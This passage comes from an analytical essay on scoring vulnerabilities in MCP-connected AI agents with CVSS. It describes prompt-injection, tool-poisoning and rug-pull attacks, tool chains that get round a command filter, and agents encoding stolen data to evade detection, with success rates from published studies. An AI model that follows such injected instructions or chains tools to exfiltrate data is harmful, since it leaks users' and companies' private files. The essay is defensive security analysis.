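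The guide's table has no row for MSC, MSI or MSA, the three metrics for harm to other systems. Unlike the other eight modified metrics, these three also have no section of their own, and every vector in the worked example leaves harm to other systems at None.

The omission is understandable in a guide about servers and network equipment, because an inventory can hold most of the relevant facts about a machine. For the ticket agent, someone would have to find out which tools are connected today, which accounts they use and what those accounts can open. The agent's settings file might list the tools and accounts, but what the accounts can open depends on permissions in the document store and the mail server, which other teams may run.

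In *Contextualization of Third-Party Cloud Security Findings* (2026), about half of the verdicts on security findings depended on evidence outside the resource that the original tool had flagged. Those findings came from cloud security products and were unrelated to CVSS, so the proportion may not apply to agents. The result still suggests that an inventory entry for the affected system will often be insufficient.

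### Security requirements and harm to other systems

Even a customer who knows exactly what the agent can reach cannot use the security requirements to weight the impacts on other systems (SC, SI and SA). The requirements enter the calculation through EQ6, which pairs them only with VC, VI and VA. Debian's program follows FIRST's specification on this.

If an attack only leaks files from the document store, the effect of the requirement depends on which system the analyst assigns the files to.

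| Which system the files belong to | Confidentiality requirement High or blank | Confidentiality requirement Low |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable system | 8.7 | 7.9 |
| Another system | 7.7 | 7.7 |

In the second row, the company could be storing merger plans or old press releases, and its confidentiality requirement would make no difference.

As a workaround, a customer whose store holds only harmless files can set MSC to Low, since FIRST defines a Low loss as one without direct, serious consequences. The score then drops to 6.9. But this uses an impact metric to express the value of the files, which is what the security requirements are for. The customer also can't mark one connected system as more important than another once MSC is High.

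### Who has to do the work

The customer has to do nearly all of the environmental adjustment. NVD provides base metrics but does not assess threat, environmental or supplemental metrics, although it offers calculators for people who want to assess them.

The SIG sets out a path in the form of maturity levels:

| Level | What the organisation uses |
|---|---|
| 0 | No CVSS scores |
| 1 | Base scores only |
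| 2 | Base scores and the threat metric |
| 3 | Base scores, the threat metric and environmental metrics |

An organisation can add a plus sign to any level above zero if it also uses the supplemental metrics.

Threat information comes before environmental information because it is cheaper and easier to get. CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities is free, and a short program can check each CVE identifier against it. For the environmental metrics, the SIG warns that there are "few, if any, external sources", so organisations have to produce the data themselves. The SIG expects this work to take more time and resources than the move from level 1 to level 2. It strongly recommends an asset database, which organisations then have to keep complete and trustworthy. Banks already have some of this data because central banks require them to record the confidentiality, integrity and availability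 needs of their systems.

The SIG notes that a typical asset database is far from fully accurate, but argues that some data is better than none. It considers manual analysis impractical for an organisation with tens of thousands of systems, and recommends starting with metrics that are easy to fill in automatically, such as Attack Vector and the security requirements. For example, if a section of the network is behind a firewall, a program can change the scores for every machine in it.

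That advice is sensible for a large network, but it leaves the metrics for connected systems among the last to be set. A company can't easily set them in bulk because they depend on both the flaw and the tools. It also has to decide when to update them, because the standard has no timetable for updating environmental metrics. An agent's tools can change within a day, as they did when the ticket agent gained access to a mailbox between Monday and Tuesday.

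The guide is less clear about what a company gets for this effort. The SIG cautions readers not to interpret the maturity levels as a measure of accuracy, but in the conclusion it tells auditors that a score becomes more accurate for an environment as the customer adds information. The second claim is reasonable only if the information is correct and up to date.

### How many organisations use environmental scores

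The most direct figures come from *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 196 people who used CVSS at work. The answers date from the winter of 2020–21, when version 3.1 was current and the threat metrics were called temporal metrics. Respondents were asked how their workplace mainly used the base score and how they thought it should be used.

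| Use of the base score | At work | In the respondent's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Without adaptation | 108 | 52 |
| Adapted with the environmental score | 26 | 34 |
| Adapted with the temporal score | 14 | 16 |
| Adapted with both | 25 | 63 |
| Other, unknown or not used | 23 | 31 |

About a quarter of participants (51) worked somewhere that used the environmental score, while about half (97) thought it should be used. The paper's text gives 55% as the share of participants who use the optional scores, but in *CVSS – Main Survey – Results*, the data file released with the paper, 55% is the share whose workplaces use the base score without adaptation.

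Even a quarter may be too high for organisations in general. The researchers recruited through security mailing lists, Reddit and technology news sites, and accepted only people already assessing flaws with CVSS, so companies that just read the score from a scanner would not have qualified. Respondents spent a median of five minutes on each flaw, which is hardly enough time to trace what an agent's accounts can access.

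Asked in the survey how they usually rate impact, 121 people said they considered a realistic scenario, which could include characteristics of their own company. Only 65 chose the reasonable worst case, which the rules for base scores require. An analyst who has already allowed for the company's circumstances in the base score may count them again in the environmental score. Customers who start from a vendor's score have a similar problem if they don't know which deployment the vendor assumed.

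More recent surveys ask about context in general rather than environmental scores. Axonius' *We asked 600+ security pros how they prioritize exposures* reports on a 2026 survey of 662 IT and security professionals in the United States, conducted with the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. In the survey, 56% of organisations relied mainly on scoring systems like CVSS to set priorities. Only 23% always applied contextual data to their investigations, and 27% never did. Axonius sells software for managing this kind of data, so it has an interest in finding that organisations underuse it. A team can also apply context without calculating an environmental score, for example by moving a public-facing server to the top of its list. The share of organisations that calculate environmental scores could therefore be well below the share that use context.

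## How connected tools change the harm a flaw can do

A malicious support ticket contains only text, so any damage comes from the tool calls the model makes after reading it. The attacker's instructions have little effect if the agent has no suitable tool. A customer setting the metrics for harm to other systems has to work out which systems those calls could affect.

### From untrusted text to stolen data

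*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) breaks this kind of theft into three steps. One tool brings in text that an attacker wrote, another reads private data, and a third sends the data out. In the paper's example, someone asks an AI assistant for recent social media posts about a conference. One post contains hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them. It opens a local settings file containing access keys and emails the contents to the attacker. The user gets the posts they asked for and may notice nothing.

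As in the ticket example, each tool works as designed. The requests to the file and mail tools don't show whether they came from the user's question or a stranger's post.

Zhao and colleagues blame two gaps in the design of MCP. The protocol doesn't separate the text an agent has read from its decisions about which tool to call next, and it doesn't limit a task to the permissions it needs. The assistant can access a settings file, for example, even when it only needs to search for posts. Security engineers call a program like this a confused deputy, because someone without authority tricks it into using its own. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) makes the same comparison and notes that secure components can be insecure in combination.

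Attacks like this are compositional, meaning that the harm needs two or more tools together. For the ticket agent, the same malicious ticket could have these effects:

| Connected tools | What a stranger could achieve |
|---|---|
| Ticket reader only | A misleading summary |
| Ticket reader and document store | Confidential text in a summary, which does harm if the wrong person reads it |
| Ticket reader and email | Other customers' tickets sent to an outside address |
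| Ticket reader, document store and email | Company files sent to an outside address |

Neither the document store nor the mailbox alone lets the stranger steal company files. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists the presence of a tool as a typical precondition for attacks that work through tools. For attacks on cloud services, it lists an access token with excessive permissions.

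Besides email, Zhao and colleagues used a Slack message, a Notion page and a new entry in a project tracker to get data out in their experiments. One tool can also carry out several steps of an attack. Snyk Labs reported an attack that needed only two MCP servers, and *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) uses it as its main example. A server with web access brought in the attacker's page, a file converter read the private data, and the first server then sent the data out. The agent might also encode the data or split it across several channels to avoid detection, according to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems.

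A customer assessing an agent therefore has to check what its tools can do, whatever they are called. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out.

Combined tools can also do damage other than theft. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an MCP server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands. The second tool refuses dangerous commands, such as the one that deletes files, but it checks only the text of the command it is given. An attacker can therefore use the first tool to write a forbidden command into a script and the second to run the script. An automated code review could easily miss the problem because neither tool calls the other.

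### Where an attack can begin

In the ticket example, the instructions arrive in retrieved content. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026), a study of data flows in MCP servers, also counts web responses, files, system logs and the output of other programs as possible sources. An attacker only has to write somewhere the agent will read. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) classes forwarding such text to another tool without restricting where it can go as a developer's mistake. That is fair when one developer built both tools. When the tools come from different companies, neither controls the connection, because the model makes it while the agent is running.

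An attack can also begin with a tool's description, a method researchers call tool poisoning. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that adds two numbers. Its description contained instructions for the model to first read two private files and pass their contents to the tool in a spare field. The tool can't open files itself, so the attack works only if the agent has another way to read them.

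A server can change after the user has approved it, which researchers call a rug pull. Almost all MCP applications automatically enable new tools when a server adds them, according to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025). Even a change made without malice can increase the harm a flaw can do. If the maker of a code-hosting server adds a tool that deletes repositories, every connected agent can use it, and so can anyone who injects instructions into one of those agents. The user may never learn that the possible harm has grown.

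The fourth starting point is an ordinary coding error in a server. In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) ran automated code analysis on 222 open-source MCP servers written in Python and found at least one recognised type of weakness in 191 of them (86%). Code analysis produces false alarms, so the 191 may include servers that an attacker could not break into. But a real flaw matters more once an agent can reach it. A stranger normally can't reach a server that accepts requests only from programs on the same computer. If an agent on that computer reads the stranger's ticket and passes part of it to the server, the stranger can reach the flaw indirectly.

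Coding errors suit CVSS best and instructions in retrieved content suit it least, as the published scores for real incidents show.

### Incidents and their published scores

EchoLeak is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office documents and email. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, shows that Microsoft and NVD scored it differently. A flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects AI applications to MCP servers on other machines, has a score from JFrog (2025), the security company that discovered it. All three scores use version 3.1 and describe a low-complexity attack over a network that needs no privileges and causes a High loss of confidentiality. They differ in the other metrics:

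| Flaw | Scored by | User Interaction | Scope | Integrity | Availability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | Microsoft | None | Changed | Low | None | 9.3 |
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | NVD | None | Unchanged | None | None | 7.5 |
| mcp-remote (CVE-2025-6514) | JFrog | Required | Changed | High | High | 9.6 |

Microsoft and NVD agree that EchoLeak is easy to exploit and exposes data. They disagree on whether the harm crosses a security boundary (Scope) and whether the attacker can also alter anything (Integrity). Changing only Scope in NVD's vector raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, near the top of the high band, and changing Integrity as well raises it to 9.3. Scope therefore accounts for more than half of the gap.

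In the same record, CISA rates the technical impact as "total", the most severe rating available, whereas NVD's vector includes no loss of integrity or availability.

A customer can't tell from the record which tools mattered. The only description is that injected commands let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network, with no mention of where the commands came from, what Copilot read or how the data left. The record lists Copilot as a service that only Microsoft hosts, so customers had no software of their own to patch. Still, neither vector would help a company decide whether to disconnect a mailbox from a similar assistant.

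The mcp-remote flaw is much closer to what CVSS was built for. When a user connects to a server that requires a login, the server sends the address of its login page. A malicious server can send a crafted address that makes mcp-remote run commands on the user's computer, as Intruder's *CVE-2025-6514* explains. The CVSS vector lists User Interaction as Required because a user must connect to an untrusted server. No other tool has to be present, and the model doesn't have to follow any instructions.

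A fixed score works reasonably well here because the attacker takes over the computer no matter which tools the agent has. What the attacker can reach from that computer still varies, as with any flaw of this type. Intruder lists NVD's status for the flaw as "Deferred" and shows only JFrog's score.

EchoLeak and mcp-remote have similar CVSS scores if one uses Microsoft's figure, but their estimated chances of being exploited differ widely. EPSS gave EchoLeak about a 7% chance of exploitation within 30 days in mid-November 2026. It gave mcp-remote 77% earlier that month, according to GCVE.

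A third case has no CVE identifier or score. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, May 2025) described an attack through GitHub's official MCP server. GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. The attacker files an issue, a kind of public comment, with hidden instructions in a victim's public repository. When the victim's agent reads the issue, it follows the instructions, reads the victim's private repositories and copies what it finds there into the public one.

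The attack needs tools that can read issues, read private files and propose changes to a public repository, and GitHub's server provides all three. The agent can see private repositories because it works through the user's account, so the attack doesn't exploit a bug in the server, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the researchers called the problem architectural and said users could avoid it by checking each action, but suspected that many choose "always allow" instead.

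Only one account, the documentation for a small security project, mentions the missing CVE identifier. That document, *Exfil through an approved tool* by akhilesharora, says the case has no CVE because Invariant Labs did not present it as a server bug to patch.

Giving this attack a base score would not be especially hard. Many developers have both public and private repositories, so the reasonable worst case is clear, and a single product supplies every tool. But the CVE catalogue lists flaws in components, and the researchers said that this component had no flaw. A security team that works only from CVE Records would therefore never see the attack, however well it adjusted its scores.

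GitHub (2025) changed the server that August so that it scans tool requests involving public repositories for passwords and keys, and blocks any request that contains them. Private text or code that contains neither would presumably still get through.

A 2026 case shows that the line between a flaw and intended behaviour can be unclear. Zha and colleagues reported a problem in a widely used MCP server that lets agents operate a web browser. The initial response was that the problem was out of scope, but a later patch fixed the same unsafe handling of file paths. One demonstration in their paper, probably of this flaw, leaks a file by combining tools that open a page, click on it and upload a file. Zha and colleagues introduce the case without a CVE identifier or a score.

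Even when someone calculates a score, it can be low. *SkillVetBench* (2026) reports average CVSS 4.0 base scores of 1.84 for malicious agent skills that expose data and 2.30 for those that bring in harmful components from elsewhere. Both averages are in the low band, although the language model that judged the skills called them suspicious. Every malicious category also averaged at least 1.8 out of 3 for how much it adds to attacks involving other components. These figures are weak evidence against CVSS, which scores accidental flaws and was never meant to identify malicious software. They do suggest that a low base score is a poor guide to how much a component can contribute to a larger attack.

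### Experiments that change the tools

Zhao and colleagues measured how many existing tools could supply a step in a theft. They collected 1,360 MCP servers offering 12,230 tools, used a language model and human reviewers to sort the tools by what they could do, and then ran the candidates in a real AI application. They found that 1,062 tools (8.7%) could bring in outside text, read private data or send data out. These tools came from 370 servers (27.2%).

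Most of the tools that Zhao and colleagues call exploitable are ordinary, useful tools. For example, a tool that fetches web pages counts as exploitable because it can fetch pages. The true share may be higher than 8.7%, since about 30% of the servers needed accounts that were hard to obtain, and others needed complicated software or failed to run.

Of the 1,062 tools, 1,043 could do only one of the three steps, and two could do all three. Inspecting tools individually could therefore understate the risk, because an agent can combine them. With 487 tools for bringing text in, 406 for reading private data and 190 for sending data out, there are about 37.6 million ways to choose one for each step. Most of these combinations would never appear in a real agent, but no vendor could assess even the plausible ones in advance.

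The researchers then tested each of ten combinations of popular tools ten times. They counted an attack as successful if the private data arrived. They used the coding application Cursor with its default model and set it to run tools without asking the user. The table shows six of the ten combinations.

| Text came in through | Private data came from | Data went out through | Successes in 10 trials |
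|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Local file | Gmail | 8 |
| Web page | Settings of a desktop tool | Notion page | 7 |
| Web page | Excel workbook | Shared online document | 6 |
| Microsoft 365 email | Microsoft 365 email | Microsoft 365 email | 3 |
| Web page | Database | Project tracker | 1 |
| Web page | Work-planning board | Music collection website | 0 |

The paper's headline result is that nine of the ten combinations worked at least once. Overall, the attack succeeded in 36 of 100 trials. The combination that never worked would have required the model to put work plans into the name of a music folder, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that models are less likely to link tools with unrelated purposes. This is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it because most of the combinations differed in all three tools. Ten trials per combination are also too few to distinguish two successes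 from four, although the difference between eight and none is harder to attribute to chance.

Zha and colleagues analysed 10,121 servers with an automated scanner, and about 31% of its reports involved a chain of tools within one server. In a sample of 100 servers, analysts confirmed 19 such chains by carrying them out in an isolated test environment. When they ran the last tool in each chain without the earlier one, the harmful effect never appeared.

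The last tool was identical in both runs, so its code alone can't explain the harm. But the sample is small and covers only chains inside a single server, where one maker could in principle fix the combination, so it isn't direct evidence about tools from different makers.

Connected tools can also leak data without an attack. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary office and programming tasks with eight trusted MCP servers connected. They planted fake passwords and keys in the files and databases, then checked whether the agents copied them somewhere they didn't belong. In tasks that didn't require copying secrets, such as writing a report about a project, the five models tested still leaked them in 11.5% to 41.3% of runs.

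For GPT-5.4, the share of runs with a leak ranged from 0% to 74.4% depending on the route the data took, and leaks were most common when the agent copied information out of a browser. On a rough statistical measure, the route accounted for 62.2% of the variation between runs and the choice of model for 32.0%. The agents had the same eight servers throughout, so the study compares ways of using one set of tools, not different sets. It still shows that a customer would need to know more than which tools are connected.

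Instructions to the agent also mattered. In a further test with three models, extra warnings in the prompt cut the leak rate to as little as 0.3%, though general reminders had only a modest effect. Two companies with the same model and tools could therefore face very different risks if one wrote better instructions.

### Experiments that change the client or the model

The client, the application that runs the agent, can block a request or ask the user about it. In November 2025, Huang and colleagues tested four tool-poisoning attacks on seven clients: reading private files, secretly logging the user's activity, creating a deceptive link and running a program from the internet.

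| Client | Succeeded | Partly succeeded | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cline | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Langflow | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Desktop | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Continue | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Huang and colleagues report attack success rates from 0% for Claude Desktop to 100% for Cursor. That range is correct if only complete successes count, but four other clients also scored 0% by that measure, and no client blocked all four attacks. Two of the blocks had little to do with security measures, because Gemini CLI and Claude Code run in a text terminal, where the test could not produce a disguised link.

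The paper argues that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Its results don't really support this, because the clients didn't all use the same model. Cursor chose among several models by default, while Claude Desktop, Continue and Claude Code all used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those three had almost the same results: each had three attacks blocked and one partly successful, though a different one each time. In several cases, the only protection came from the model refusing the instructions.

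Zhao and colleagues kept the tools fixed, using the web page, local file and Gmail combination, and varied the client and the model separately across five clients and up to seven model settings. They made 15 attempts on each pairing, five with each of three styles of instruction. No attempt succeeded against GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 in any client, including Cursor. Attempts succeeded 45 times out of 60 against DeepSeek R1 and 53 times out of 75 against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

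Cursor's poor result in the other study may therefore be due in large part to the models it was using, although the two studies tested different attacks, one hidden in a web page and the other in a tool description. The client can still matter when a model is neither very resistant nor very vulnerable. The attack on GPT-4.1 succeeded in 9 of 15 attempts in the client Codex and in none of 15 in Cline. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

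The maker of an MCP server can't know which client and model a customer will use, and no base metric covers either. The closest is User Interaction, which a customer might change to Active if the client asks for approval. That change reflects a real check only if people read what they approve. Huang and colleagues report that users of Claude Desktop and Cline may have to scroll sideways to see everything a tool is about to receive, and stolen data can be outside the visible part of the window.

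## Whether one score per flaw can keep the right order

A security team that sorts flaws by severity needs the scores to be in the right order, even if the numbers are a little off. A vendor's scores could still be useful if the vendor misjudged every customer's setup, provided the worse flaw always got the higher score. With agents, whether one score per flaw can keep the right order depends on whether connecting a tool can change which of two flaws is worse.

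### The rank-reversal argument

I(v,T) is the impact of flaw v when an agent has tool set T, and s(v) is a fixed score, such as a base score, that is the same for every tool set. The score orders flaws correctly for T if, for any two flaws v and w, s(v) > s(w) whenever I(v,T) > I(w,T).

Suppose flaw A does less harm than flaw B with tool set T₁, and more harm with tool set T₂:

I(A,T₁) < I(B,T₁) and I(A,T₂) > I(B,T₂)

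The score must have s(A) < s(B) to be right for T₁ and s(A) > s(B) to be right for T₂, and no two numbers can satisfy both. One such reversal rules out a fixed score that is right for every tool set. More metrics, a finer scale or better experts wouldn't help, because the proof uses only the fact that s(v) does not depend on T.

If no two flaws ever switch order from one tool set to another, a fixed score can keep the right order. One such score is the sum of a flaw's impacts over all the tool sets. A flaw that is worse than another with some tool sets and at least as bad with the rest will have the larger sum.

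Ordinary software often comes close to this condition. If a company moves a server from a test network to the payroll department, most of the server's flaws become more serious and keep roughly the same order. There are exceptions, since a leak matters more than a crash for an archive of medical records and less for a public train timetable. Such reversals predate agents, and CVSS has environmental metrics partly to deal with them. Agents make the problem harder because connecting one mailbox can greatly increase the harm from prompt injection without changing the harm from an ordinary crash bug.

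The proof doesn't show how common reversals are, and there is little evidence on this. In *SkillVetBench*, the average CVSS scores for malicious agent skills were low, but they ranked the six categories of skill in nearly the same order as the paper's ratings for "chain amplification", or how much a skill adds to attacks involving other components. Of the 15 pairs of categories, 12 have the same order on both measures, two have opposite orders and one ties on chain amplification. Averages can hide reversals between individual skills, so this is only weak evidence that fixed scores may be better at ranking flaws than at measuring how severe they are.

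### A worked example with two flaws

Suppose the ticket agent now accepts tickets only from staff accounts. Flaw A is the agent's prompt injection flaw, which lets anyone with an ordinary account file a ticket containing hidden instructions. Flaw B is a command injection flaw in a report converter that runs on a separate company server. Anyone with an ordinary account can enter a crafted file name that makes the converter run commands, and so take over that server.

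Both attacks work over the network and require a low-privilege account but no action by another user. They share the exploitability values `AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:L/UI:N`, so any difference in score comes from their impact.

| Tools connected to the agent | Impact of flaw A | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket system only | Low loss of integrity in the summaries | 5.3 | 8.7 |
| Document store and email as well | The same, plus a High loss of confidentiality | 6.3 or 7.1 | 8.7 |
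| Administrator's command tool and cloud account as well | High in all six respects | 9.4 | 8.7 |

Flaw B has a High impact on its own server and none elsewhere, which puts it in set 100200, scored 8.7 in Debian's lookup table. Flaw A moves from set 102201, at 5.3, to set 100100, at 9.4. The scoring code from FIRST and Red Hat (2023) subtracts nothing from these three scores. In the middle row, flaw A scores 7.1 if the document store is part of the vulnerable system and 6.3 if it is a separate system.

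A company in the first two rows should repair B first, and a company in the last row should repair A first. Whether the vendor's single score for A is above or below 8.7, it puts the wrong flaw first for some customers.

The example depends on the converter being isolated from the agent. If both ran on the same machine, an attacker who exploited B could probably take the agent's stored logins and use the mailbox and cloud account too. B would be at least as bad as A whatever tools the agent had, so the order would never change and a fixed score would be good enough. Isolating systems is sound practice, but it makes reversals in the order more likely.

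### Scoring the worst tool set

A vendor could avoid guessing by scoring every flaw as though the customer had connected the most dangerous tools, so that no customer would get a score that was too low. But flaw A would then get 9.4 everywhere, and a company whose agent only writes summaries would repair it before flaw B.

The CVSS SIG asks only for a "reasonable" worst case, which is less extreme than the worst imaginable one. A vendor that went further could no longer use most of the scale. If all six impacts were High, only the five exploitability metrics could distinguish flaws, and their 144 possible combinations produce only ten different scores. Every flaw exploitable over a network would score between 8.7 and 10.0, a range not much wider than the margin of error on a single score.

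Ties can appear even without this assumption. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, rated many threats at the same severity level using CVSS 3.1 and OWASP's general risk-rating method. Most of the jailbreaks it covers (attacks that get a model to disregard its restrictions) had identical answers for both impact and ease of attack. Some ties are unsurprising because severity levels are broad, but identical answers also give identical scores, so a finer scale wouldn't separate these jailbreaks.

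### Scoring a typical tool set

A vendor could instead assume the tools a typical customer connects. This keeps the scores spread out, and it works well for a product that nearly everyone uses in the same way, because only the few customers with unusual setups would get the wrong order.

If customers differ widely, the ranking depends on how the vendor defines "typical". Suppose 80% of customers have connected the administrator's tools and 20% use the agent only for summaries. If the vendor averages the two scores, A gets 0.8 × 9.4 + 0.2 × 5.3, or about 8.6, which is just below B's 8.7. The published order would be wrong for the 80% of customers who need A ranked first. A would come first only if more than about 83% of customers had connected the administrator's tools.

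The vendor could instead follow the majority, but with three flaws the majority's preferences may not form a consistent order. Suppose customers fall into three equal groups, where the first needs the order A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B. Two groups out of three need A above B, two need B above C, and two need C above A. Whichever flaw gets the top score, a majority needs one specific other flaw above it. This is Condorcet's paradox. It requires a fairly even split between customers, so it may not come up often.

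CVSS lets vendors add information without changing the score. The supplemental metric Value Density records whether one attack gives control of few resources or many. FIRST's examples are a single email client and a central email server. An agent could resemble either, depending on which login its owner gives it, so the vendor would still have to decide which customer's setup to describe.

### Rescoring each deployment

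The proof applies only to scores that ignore the tool set, and an environmental score can take the tools into account. A company in the last row of the example can start from the vendor's 5.3 for flaw A, set all six modified impact metrics to High and get 9.4. A company that uses the agent only for summaries can leave the score at 5.3. Both companies then rank A and B correctly, using only the existing standard.

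The CVSS SIG recommends this kind of adjustment. It says base scores from scanners "provide little value" for assessing impact in a specific environment, and the guide reports large savings in effort from using environmental metrics. The rank-reversal argument is therefore an objection to sorting by base scores alone, which FIRST also advises against, and not to CVSS as a whole.

Scoring a flaw for every possible tool set is a lot of work, because n optional tools allow 2ⁿ sets, which is more than a million for 20 tools. This is a problem mainly for a vendor that wants to publish every score in advance. A customer needs scores only for the tool sets it runs, but it needs new ones when the tools change.

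Suppose a company has 40 agents, each with 30 unrepaired flaws and one tool change a week. Rescoring an agent's flaws after each change would mean 62,400 assessments a year across the company. At five minutes each, the median time per flaw in the survey by Wunder and colleagues, that is 5,200 hours, or about three full-time jobs. The company could skip many of these assessments, because connecting a mailbox doesn't affect a flaw like B, but someone would still have to work out which ones to skip.

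Language models might help rescore flaws for each deployment. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) includes a benchmark in which models reassess the CVSS vectors of real flaws for a particular package, service or deployment. The paper's own models did better than the baselines and other open security models. AI has improved a lot since then, so choosing the metric values may no longer be the main obstacle. The model would still need an accurate list of the agent's tools, accounts and permissions, which many companies don't have.

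Another way to save work is to group tools by what they let an attacker do. A theft has three steps: bringing in text, reading private data and sending data out. Each step is either available or not, so there are eight combinations however many tools there are, and a vendor could publish a score for each. This would go beyond the wording of FIRST's rule on publishing several base scores for one flaw, but it would fit the rule's purpose.

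Hossain and colleagues' tests of malicious agent skills offer some support for grouping. Confirmed attacks came mainly from tools that write files, run commands or start other processes. Read-only tools produced almost none, although the agents used them often. The tests ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, so the proportions may differ now. Groups also hide differences in what is at stake. A tool that reads one person's calendar would be in the same group as one that reads the whole company's payroll.

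### Tools that do harm only together

One could score each tool once and then combine the scores for whichever tools an agent has. Ten tools would then need ten scores instead of 1,024. This works only if the harm from two tools together can be calculated from their separate scores.

Stealing company files through the ticket agent requires both the document store and the mailbox, so each tool alone scores 0 for this one kind of harm. Adding the two scores or taking the higher one still gives 0, even though the tools together can cause serious harm.

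A better formula wouldn't solve this, because a single number per tool doesn't record what the tool does. Two document stores without a mailbox also score 0 each, and an attacker can't steal anything with both. The formula would have to rate the same pair of zeros as serious harm in one case and no harm in the other.

The chain amplification rating has the same limit. Hossain and colleagues rate each skill from 0 to 3, and their example of a dangerous combination is reading data and then sending it out. A high rating is a useful warning to someone deciding whether to install the skill, but it doesn't identify which other skill would complete the attack.

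A company could add a separate score for each pair of tools. Zha and colleagues point out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tools. In their sample of 100 servers, those with links between tools had up to 32 tools each. Thirty-two tools form 496 pairs, which a program could handle and a patient analyst possibly could too. Many of the pairs may not matter. The researchers' scanner checked whether one tool could feed data to another or make it usable, and it rejected 79% of the candidate links.

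But pairs don't cover every attack. Zha and colleagues checked 20 reported chains by hand, and nine of them involved three or four tools, as did about 60% of all 8,422 reported chains. The scanner stopped at four tools, so these figures exclude any longer chains. The follow-up tests compared each full chain only with its last tool, so some three- or four-tool chains may contain a shorter chain that would do the same damage.

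The confirmed chains came from nine of the 100 servers. Separate tool scores might therefore be adequate for many servers used on their own. An agent that uses several servers has more ways to combine tools, and the study didn't test chains between servers.

### Guidance on chained vulnerabilities

FIRST's CVSS User Guide lets analysts score an attack that chains several flaws and publish that score alongside the scores for the individual flaws. The chain score combines the exploitability metrics of the flaw that lets the attacker in with the impact metrics of the flaw that does the most damage.

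In the guide's example, one flaw lets a stranger run code on a machine if a user takes part, and its impact is Low. A second flaw lets an ordinary local user take full control of the machine. The first scores 5.3 in the lookup table and the second scores 8.5. An attacker who exploits the first flaw becomes a local user and can then exploit the second. This chain combines remote access with full control and scores 8.7.

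The guide's wording doesn't quite match this example. Under the guide, analysts should use the "least-restrictive" exploitability metrics. If they chose each metric separately, they would select no user interaction, because the local flaw needs none, and the chain would score 9.3. The example still requires user interaction, which makes more sense because the attacker has to get through the first step to reach the second.

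The method would work reasonably well if the company connected the report converter to the ticket agent. A malicious ticket could then make the agent pass the crafted file name to the converter, so flaw A would lead to flaw B. The chain would score 8.7 if only staff could file tickets, and 9.3 if strangers could too, because people with no account could then reach the converter.

The mailbox is harder to include in the chain's score because it has no flaw, and therefore no CVE identifier or vector to give the analyst impact answers. FIRST counts only what an attacker gains by exploiting a vulnerability, and a mailbox that sends messages for its authorised user has no vulnerability to exploit. If someone wrote a vector for it anyway, all six impacts would be None and the score would be 0. The chain would then have only flaw A's original impact and would score 5.3, even if the attacker stole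 the company's files.

The guide does let analysts describe the conditions a chain needs. In the advisory for flaw A, an analyst could warn customers that the harm is greater if the agent can also read private files and send email. That would help people who read the advisory, but it would not affect how a program that sorts flaws by score ranks flaw A.

Something similar happened with Anthropic's official MCP server for Git, a program that tracks changes to source code. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes three flaws the security company found in the server. An attacker could use prompt injection to delete files or load them into the model's context, but also needed the Filesystem MCP server to run code.

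The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack uses the Filesystem server to write to one of Git's settings files, then triggers the Git server's tool for creating repositories. Writing files is the Filesystem server's normal function. Cyata called the two servers "a toxic combination" in a statement reported in TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws*.

An analyst could use the chaining method for the three Git flaws, but there would be no score to include for the Filesystem server. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server*, Cyata advised users to install the update and to review which servers they run together. That review is still useful after the update removes the scored flaws.

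### When the parts have different owners

The scores for one of the Git flaws, CVE-2025-68143, also differ on where the harm falls. The server could create a repository in any folder its process could reach. The official record, MITRE's *mcp-server-git's unrestricted git_init tool allows repository creation at arbitrary filesystem locations* (2025), gives a version 4.0 score of 6.5, with no impact on the vulnerable system and High impact on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of other systems. GitLab's *Advisory Database* gives a version 3.1 score of 8.8. It also rates all three impacts High, but it lists Scope as Unchanged, which places all the harm within the same security authority.

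The two versions define the boundary differently, so both scores may follow the rules. But in version 4.0, moving the three High impacts from the other systems to the vulnerable system would raise the score from 6.5 to 8.7. The Filesystem server also doesn't appear in the official record, so a customer can't tell whether the scorer assumed it was present.

The choice of version can also nearly erase the difference between two flaws. The Hacker News gives CVE-2025-68145, another of the three, scores of 7.1 in version 3 and 6.3 in version 4. That puts it 1.7 points below CVE-2025-68143 in version 3 but only 0.2 points below it in version 4. The order is the same, but a gap of 0.2 is well within the margin of error.

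The boundary has an even larger effect on flaw A. With the most dangerous tools connected, it has three possible scores:

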